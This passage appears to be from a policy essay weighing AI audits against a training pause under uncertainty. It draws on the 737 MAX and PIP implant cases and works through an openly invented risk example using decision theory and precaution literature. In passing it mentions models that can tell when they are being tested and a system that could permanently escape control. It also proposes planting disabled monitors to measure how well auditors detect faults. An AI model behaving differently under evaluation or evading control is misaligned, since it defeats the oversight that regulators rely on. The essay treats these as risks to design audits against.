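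According to a 2020 report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the simulator result, but the agency never learned of it. In a 2016 survey of such representatives, 39% of those who answered reported undue pressure.

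The FAA had much better measurements than any AI regulator. Aviation engineers agree on how to classify a failure by severity and how rare each class must be. The method still gave the wrong answer for the 737 MAX because it relied on a false assumption about pilots, and the people who knew the assumption was false worked for Boeing. An AI safety case can fail in the same way, and access to staff is one of the few ways to discover it. OpenAI's control over which employees Apollo may speak to is therefore a serious limit.

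The FAA also hesitated to use its power. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the 737 MAX might have as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it three days after the second crash, when China and many other countries had already done so. An AI licensing authority would face the same commercial pressure, with a less certain estimate of the danger.

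### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system under EU rules and inspected its premises eight times between 1998 and 2008. TÜV announced every visit in advance and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt*. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had them.

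A laboratory could have tested the silicone at any time, but TÜV's job was to check the company's quality-control system. The Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the product, but had to act if it had evidence that something was wrong. The EU now requires certifiers of such devices to make at least one surprise visit every five years. Under the EU's AI Act, the same kind of certifier, called a notified body, approves some high-risk systems.

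Surprise visits would help an AI auditor check whether a company follows its security rules or has stopped a training run, but they would help much less with a model that can tell when it is being tested. The narrow scope of TÜV's inspections is a more useful warning for AI audits. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment evaluations for six weeks, and a good result would apply only to those evaluations. A company could easily present it, or the public mistake it, as a finding that the models are safe.

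People discovered these failures because evidence from outside the audit contradicted it: a second reading from a chimney, two crashes, a series of ruptured implants. Regulators could create such a check for AI audits without waiting for an accident. With the company's help, they could secretly disable some monitors, loosen some agents' permissions and plant misleading entries in the records, then count how many of these faults the auditors found. If the auditors found 15 out of 20, their true detection rate for faults of that kind would probably be between 51% and 91%. The trial would not measure how well they detect kinds of faults that nobody had thought to plant.

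## How irreversible harm changes the comparison

Even after a trial with planted faults, a regulator would know only roughly how often auditors catch such faults, and would still have to decide whether to rely on them. In a single decision, this uncertainty often shouldn't count heavily against audits, even when the harm can't be undone, though many people feel that it should. But it can matter a great deal if the regulator must meet a safety limit or could learn more by waiting.

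### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer wants to release a new AI system that has a 5% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if released. Without any safeguard, the risk of catastrophe is 5% × 20%, or 1%.

The developer proposes to test the system and release it only if it passes. Nobody knows the tests' detection power, but the regulator thinks it is equally likely to be 95% or 40%. The alternative is a pause that is 90% dependable.

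| Measure | Share of the risk it prevents | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, if they are strong | 95% | 0.05% |
| Tests, if they are weak | 40% | 0.6% |
| Tests, on average | 67.5% | 0.325% |
| Pause, 90% dependable | 90% | 0.1% |
| Pause, 50% dependable | 50% | 0.5% |

A pause that is 90% dependable leaves less than a third of the risk that the tests leave, so the tests are not equally effective and the pause passes the necessity test. If evasion cut the pause's dependability to 50%, the tests would be both milder and more protective. The two measures protect people equally well when the pause is 67.5% dependable.

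For a single decision, only the average detection power matters. The chance of a catastrophe under testing is half of 0.05% plus half of 0.6%, or 0.325%, the same as if the tests were certain to catch 67.5% of dangerous systems. A regulator who has lowered the developer's claim of 95% to an expected 67.5% has already accounted for doubt about the tests, and lowering it again because the figure is uncertain would count that doubt twice.

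Irreversibility makes a catastrophe worse because nobody can recover from it. That is true whether the catastrophe comes from a dangerous model that the tests missed or from a developer who broke the pause, so irreversibility doesn't change the comparison.

Uncertainty about the tests' detection power also does not automatically count against them when a regulator uses them repeatedly. Suppose the same tests screen 100 such systems. If their detection power is known to be 67.5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 28%. If it is equally likely to be 95% or 40%, which averages 67.5%, the chance is about 25%. The chance is lower because the catastrophes are concentrated in the case where the tests are weak, and a second catastrophe adds little damage if the first has already destroyed everything.

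The even odds in the example are an assumption, but a regulator often doesn't need a precise figure. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* describes the view that nobody can maximise expected value under severe uncertainty, because decision makers may be unable even to say which outcome is more likely. In the example, however, the tests beat the 90% pause only if the chance that they are strong is above 91%, and they beat the 50% pause if that chance is above 18%. A regulator who could say only that the chance was between 30% and 70% would still prefer the 90% pause to the tests and the tests to the 50% pause. The bigger unknown here is how dependable the pause is.

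### A limit that must be met with confidence

The spread does matter if the regulator has to enforce a limit. Suppose the law requires the regulator to be 95% confident that the risk from any new system is below 0.4%. The tests leave an average risk of 0.325%, which is below the limit. But there is an even chance that they are weak and leave a risk of 0.6%, so the regulator can be only 50% confident that the limit is met, not the required 95%.

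A rule like this sometimes accepts more expected harm in return for more certainty about the risk. Tests known to catch exactly 62% of dangerous systems would leave a 0.38% risk and pass, even though they would let through more dangerous systems on average than the tests that failed.

The main argument for such a rule is that it gives developers a reason to find out how good their tests are. In the example, a few trials would be enough, because strong and weak tests perform so differently. If the tests caught all five planted dangerous systems, the regulator could be almost 99% sure that they were strong, and the tests would meet the limit. Real tests could have any detection power, so real trials would have to be much larger.

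The rule also applies to the pause. If the pause is equally likely to be 90% or 50% dependable, it leaves a 0.3% risk on average, slightly less than the tests do. But it also fails the rule, because there is an even chance that it leaves a 0.5% risk. A regulator who applies the rule only to the tests is assuming that the pause works.

### Planning for the worst case

Some people think a regulator should give the bad case more weight than its probability suggests. To compare this approach with the ordinary one, suppose a catastrophe does 1,000 units of harm and releasing the system brings 5 units of benefit. If the tests are strong, the chance of catastrophe is 0.05%, so releasing is worth 5 minus 0.5, or 4.5. If they are weak, the chance is 0.6%, so releasing is worth 5 minus 6, or −1. Holding the system back is worth 0 in either case, leaving evasion aside for now.

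| Choice | If the tests are strong | If the tests are weak |
|---|---|---|
| Release after testing | 4.5 | −1 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

Releasing the system has an average value of 1.75, so a regulator who goes by the average releases it. A regulator who follows maximin instead chooses the option whose worst case is least bad. The worst case is −1 for releasing and 0 for holding back, so this regulator holds the system back.

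Maximin ignores how likely each case is, so a regulator using it would make the same choice even if the chance that the tests were weak were one in a million. If the regulator looks at final outcomes, maximin also cannot rank testing against a pause that people can break, because the worst outcome of both is a catastrophe.

Another cautious rule, minimax regret, leads to the opposite choice in this example. A choice's regret is how far its outcome falls short of the best the regulator could have done, and the rule picks the choice whose maximum regret is smallest. The maximum regret is 1 for releasing the system (if the tests are weak) and 4.5 for holding it back (if they are strong), so the rule favors release. Steel notes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that defenders of precaution have appealed to both rules, even though the rules can easily conflict.

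The philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts maximin to cases that meet four conditions: nothing is known about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe, it requires very little sacrifice, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Steel replies that these conditions make the choice so easy that almost any rule would recommend the precaution. The pause in the example clearly meets only the fourth condition, and an actual pause on frontier AI would require substantial sacrifices and might not work.

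Ambiguity aversion is a milder form of the same attitude. Most people would rather bet on an urn that holds 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, even if they have no reason to expect one colour more than the other. Gollier and Treich's *Precautionary principle* lists this preference among three effects that might justify early precaution. An ambiguity-averse regulator might weight the weak case at 75% instead of 50%. The tests would then seem to leave a 0.4625% risk, and a pause only 55% dependable would look better.

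The objection is that this regulator would choose that pause, which leaves a 0.45% risk, over tests that the regulator itself estimates would leave 0.325%. If many regulators chose this way, more people would die so that officials could rely on better-known odds. And if the dependability of the pause is also unknown, the regulator should discount it too, so preferring known odds doesn't clearly favour a pause. One reply is that the 50% estimate deserves little trust when nobody has evidence for it, which is a good reason to look for evidence before deciding.

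### The value of waiting

Waiting for evidence can be valuable even to a regulator who isn't risk-averse. Economists showed this for decisions about wild land in two classic papers, Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. The second considers a ring road that would destroy forests around Paris. A government that keeps the forest can still build the road next year, but it can't get the forest back after building the road. If the government will know more next year, keeping the forest has extra value because it keeps both choices open.

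In the example, releasing the system now is worth 1.75. Suppose the regulator could instead wait and learn the tests' true detection power. If the tests proved strong, the developer would release the system, which is worth 4.5. If they proved weak, the developer would shelve it, which is worth 0, compared with −1 for releasing it. The average of 4.5 and 0 is 2.25, which is 0.5 more than the value of releasing now, so waiting is better if the delay itself loses less than 0.5 in value.

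Economists call this gain quasi-option value. It comes entirely from the case in which the tests prove weak and the developer changes its plans. If nobody learns anything during the pause, there is no gain, because the regulator will face the same choice at the same odds when the pause ends. According to the OECD's discussion of cost-benefit analysis, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

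Learning a little may not be enough either. Suppose a study during the pause would correctly identify the tests as strong or weak 80% of the time. After a result of "weak", there would still be a 20% chance that the tests were strong, and releasing would be worth 0.2 × 4.5 − 0.8 × 1, or 0.1. The developer would release the system whatever the study found, so the study would be worthless. It would be useful only if it were right more than about 82% of the time. A study that was right 90% of the time would be worth 0.225, less than half as much as one that was always right.

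The regulator could also try to learn by releasing the system, but it would learn almost nothing from a year without a catastrophe. The chance of such a year is 99.95% if the tests are strong and 99.4% if they are weak, so the probability that the tests are weak would fall only from 50% to 49.9%.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. The AI dispute is partly about this assumption. Amodei's argument that the models of 2023 were too simple to teach researchers much about alignment implies that information arrives only with development. People who think researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models are closer to Arrow and Fisher's assumption. A government could test audits by planting faults, during a pause or without one, because these tests don't need a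 more powerful model.

The figure of 0.5 also assumes that stopping prevents the harm. That is roughly true when one developer holds back one system. A pause across a whole industry that was 90% dependable would leave a 0.1% risk, an expected loss of 1 unit. If the tests proved weak, continuing the pause would then be worth −1, the same as releasing the system. Learning whether the tests were weak would no longer help anyone decide, so waiting would have no value. At 95% dependability, waiting would keep half its value. A pause meant to gain information therefore has to be more dependable than one that only has to do better than the tests.

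### When expecting better science favours going ahead

The result from the 1970s applies to all-or-nothing choices like the one in the example. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a more gradual problem, in which people consume something that may turn out to be toxic and the damage depends on their total consumption. Scientists learn more about the toxicity between the first period and the second.

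The prospect of better science affects consumption in the first period in two ways. People can consume more now because they will be able to adjust to what they learn. But their later exposure will depend on what scientists find, which makes the future more variable, and careful people prepare for that by consuming less now.

For small risks, and for risks with only two possible outcomes, Gollier and colleagues found that the second effect is stronger only if people's prudence is at least twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion is how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence is how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. Under a common way of modelling preferences, this requires relative risk aversion below 1. Someone at exactly 1 would be indifferent between keeping their wealth and taking an even chance of doubling or halving it. Many people would refuse that gamble, and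 on this model the prospect of better science is a reason for them to consume more today. Published estimates of risk aversion run from 0.1 to 100, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

Irreversibility pushes towards caution whatever people's preferences are, but the other effect can outweigh it. In one simulation, with relative risk aversion at 0.5, the prospect of much better information cut early consumption from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 when people could not undo their exposure. With relative risk aversion at 2, better information sometimes raised early consumption even when exposure was irreversible. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favourable to caution, concluding that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

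AI could fit either example. If a single system could permanently escape control, the choice resembles the forest example. If the danger builds up gradually, for example as criminals acquire copies of more and better models, the toxic substance is the better comparison, and expecting safety research to improve does not by itself justify slowing down now.

Precautions can also be hard to undo. Gollier and colleagues cite the economist Charles Kolstad, who noted that if a society invests in pollution control and then learns that the pollution does little damage, it can't immediately get its investment back. In his model, this made early precaution a mistake. The hardwired pause would have a similar drawback, because it would phase out training chips. If tests then proved excellent, developers would have to wait for new ones. A pause that leaves idle chips under inspection is easier to reverse,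 but it leaves more chips for a cheater to hide.

### Steel and Sunstein on precaution

The precautionary principle is the idea that uncertainty about a serious threat is no excuse for doing nothing. Critics complain that it is either trivial or incoherent. A weak version adds little, because hardly anyone thinks a government needs complete certainty before it acts. A strong version, which requires precaution against every plausible danger, rules out the precautions too, since they also have dangers.

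Steel tries to escape this dilemma by making the principle adjustable. Every version of it names a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. He limits the choice of version by proportionality, which has two parts:

1. Consistency: the version that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against that precaution.
2. Efficiency: among the precautions that pass the consistency test, a government should prefer the less costly ones.

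One version of the precautionary principle that Steel mentions would ban any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. It would ban training frontier models, but it would also ban a pause, which might cause irreversible harm by, for example, delaying a cure. Supporters of a pause need a narrower version, perhaps one that applies only when scientific evidence supports a specific way in which humanity could lose control of its future. That version would allow a pause if nobody had similar evidence that pausing could have the same result. Critics might answer that more capable AI could help prevent other disasters, such as an engineered pandemic, but they would need evidence as good as the evidence about AI's dangers.

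Efficiency resembles the necessity test, and the result depends on the details of the version. Suppose the version calls for any precaution that brings the risk in the example below 0.4% on average. Both the tests and the 90% pause do this, and the tests cost less, so they are the efficient choice. If the version requires 95% confidence, only the pause qualifies. Steel adds that cost comparisons should not make uncertainty a reason for continual delay. On his view, a regulator could not put off every restriction until someone had measured detection power.

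A review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Steel's approach could count the same harm two or three times. Cautious scientists would report that a technology may be harmful, and regulators would then judge that report by a cautious rule they had chosen under a cautious policy. Similarly, with AI, one official might discount the tests' claimed detection power, another might require 95% confidence, and a minister might then plan for the worst case. Each step is defensible, but together they could rule out tests that nearly everyone involved thought were probably good.

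In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes two reasons for precaution. The first applies when harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood. He argues that they should then pay for an "option" to prevent the harm later. An option costs less than full prevention, and it is worth at most what its holder gains by using it. Building the legal and technical means to stop AI training, as MIRI's fallback plan proposes, would be such an option. Its value depends on governments noticing the danger in time. Poor tests therefore make the option less valuable, although they also increase the need for it.

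Sunstein's second reason applies to catastrophes, against which he recommends special precautions aimed at the worst case. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three grounds for this. First, people sometimes fail to grasp the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Second, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. The third ground is the difference between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't.

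The first two grounds concern human error. They give a reason to distrust an official who announces that the tests are good enough, since the official may have underrated the catastrophe or may want to avoid an unpopular decision. They would not justify a penalty on the tests in the example, because the calculation already counts the catastrophe at its full 1,000 units. Only the third ground supports giving the worst case extra weight in the calculation, and it is open to the objections to maximin and ambiguity aversion.

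### The harm that delay does

People who oppose a pause point out that delay could also cause irreversible harm. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, everyone who died during a pause would have lost that chance for good. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

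His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400. Launching it would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. A better question is when to launch, since safety research may reduce the risk while people wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after success (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula implies that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

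(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. A 50% risk would then justify waiting a little over nine years, and a 20% risk about eight months. If research halves the risk every year, the threshold falls to 3.4%, because each year of waiting reduces the risk more. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the threshold rises to 69%, because people would die during the wait for very little reduction in risk. In the invented example the untreated risk is only 1%, so waiting would be justified under this model only if research could cut the risk by more than 90% a year.

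Further versions of the model discount the future, allow for risk aversion and let safety research speed up once developers have a finished system to study. In these versions, the best plan is often to pause for months or a few years at that point, just before full deployment. When one version adds safety tests that can be wrong, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. Bostrom stresses that the tests are valuable only if decision makers act on the results. His conclusions therefore favour something like a late conditional pause over an immediate one.

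A developer can also lose its lead by waiting. Bostrom thinks one of the more attractive kinds of pause is for a leading developer to use up its lead on safety work, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But the developer can use its lead only once, so if it stops for six months over a system that turns out to be harmless, it may have no time left when it builds a dangerous one. Keeping the lead therefore has option value, just as not releasing the system does. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do lasting damage, such as moving research into military programmes or becoming a permanent ban.

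Supporters of a pause reply that the death toll overstates the harm of pausing the next generation of models, because those models would not end ageing. Bostrom himself doubts that systems slightly short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, since new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach people around the world. Supporters add that doctors and drug companies could keep using existing models during a pause.

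Another reply is that extinction is permanent, while a government can lift a needless pause. This reply is strong for a pause of a few months and weaker for one that would be hard to lift. Lifting a pause also can't help people who died during it. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backwards, and that some people use the word to mean that a loss is unique in kind. Deaths during a pause are irreversible in the first sense, and extinction is irreversible in both.

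The most far-reaching reply counts people who don't exist yet. Extinction would prevent all future generations, whereas a delay would only make them wait. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces this argument to Bostrom's earlier essay *Astronomical Waste*, but rejects it. Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people alive now, and he says that it doesn't imply any particular policy. Someone who gives future generations full weight could accept his arithmetic and still favour a pause of decades, while someone who cares only about existing people could reject that pause, even if the two agreed about how well the tests work.

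### What the pause is worth at the balancing step

At the balancing step, supporters of the 90% pause have to show that the losses it causes are justified by the 0.225 percentage points of risk it removes beyond what the tests remove. The pause is justified only if those losses are less than 0.225% of the loss from a catastrophe, or 2.25 units if a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units. A pause that kept the system off the market permanently would give up benefits worth 5 units, so it would not be justified.

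The result depends on how much credit the regulator gives the tests:

| Detection power the regulator assumes | Risk the pause removes beyond the tests | Value of that reduction | Against a cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no credit for unproven tests) | 0.9 points | 9 | The pause is justified |
| 40% (the worst case) | 0.5 points | 5 | A tie |
| 67.5% (the expected figure) | 0.225 points | 2.25 | The pause costs too much |
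| 95% (the developer's claim) | None; the tests do better | None | The pause fails the necessity test |

A regulator who gives unproven tests no credit would therefore keep a pause that the expected figures don't support, because giving them no credit makes the pause appear to achieve four times as much.

A temporary pause has smaller downsides than a permanent one, but it may also achieve less. If the developer releases the same system after two years under the same tests, the pause has only postponed the 0.325% risk. A temporary pause can prevent the harm only if someone uses the time to improve the tests or the system, or to find out that the system should never be released.

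The case for a pause depends on the size of the possible harm as much as on detection power. With the expected figures, and if pausing forgoes a benefit of 5 units, the pause is justified once a catastrophe would do more than about 2,200 units of harm, roughly 440 times the benefit of releasing the system. A cyberattack that closed banks for a week might fall below that threshold. Human extinction would be far above it on most people's values, unless the benefits of the system were enormous too.

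Some people would go further and treat extinction as infinitely bad. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* notes that most defenders of precaution avoid this and accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. If extinction were infinitely bad, only the remaining risk would matter, regardless of what a pause sacrificed. A pause that was 90% dependable would then be better than the tests, but if evasion cut its dependability to 67%, the tests would be better.
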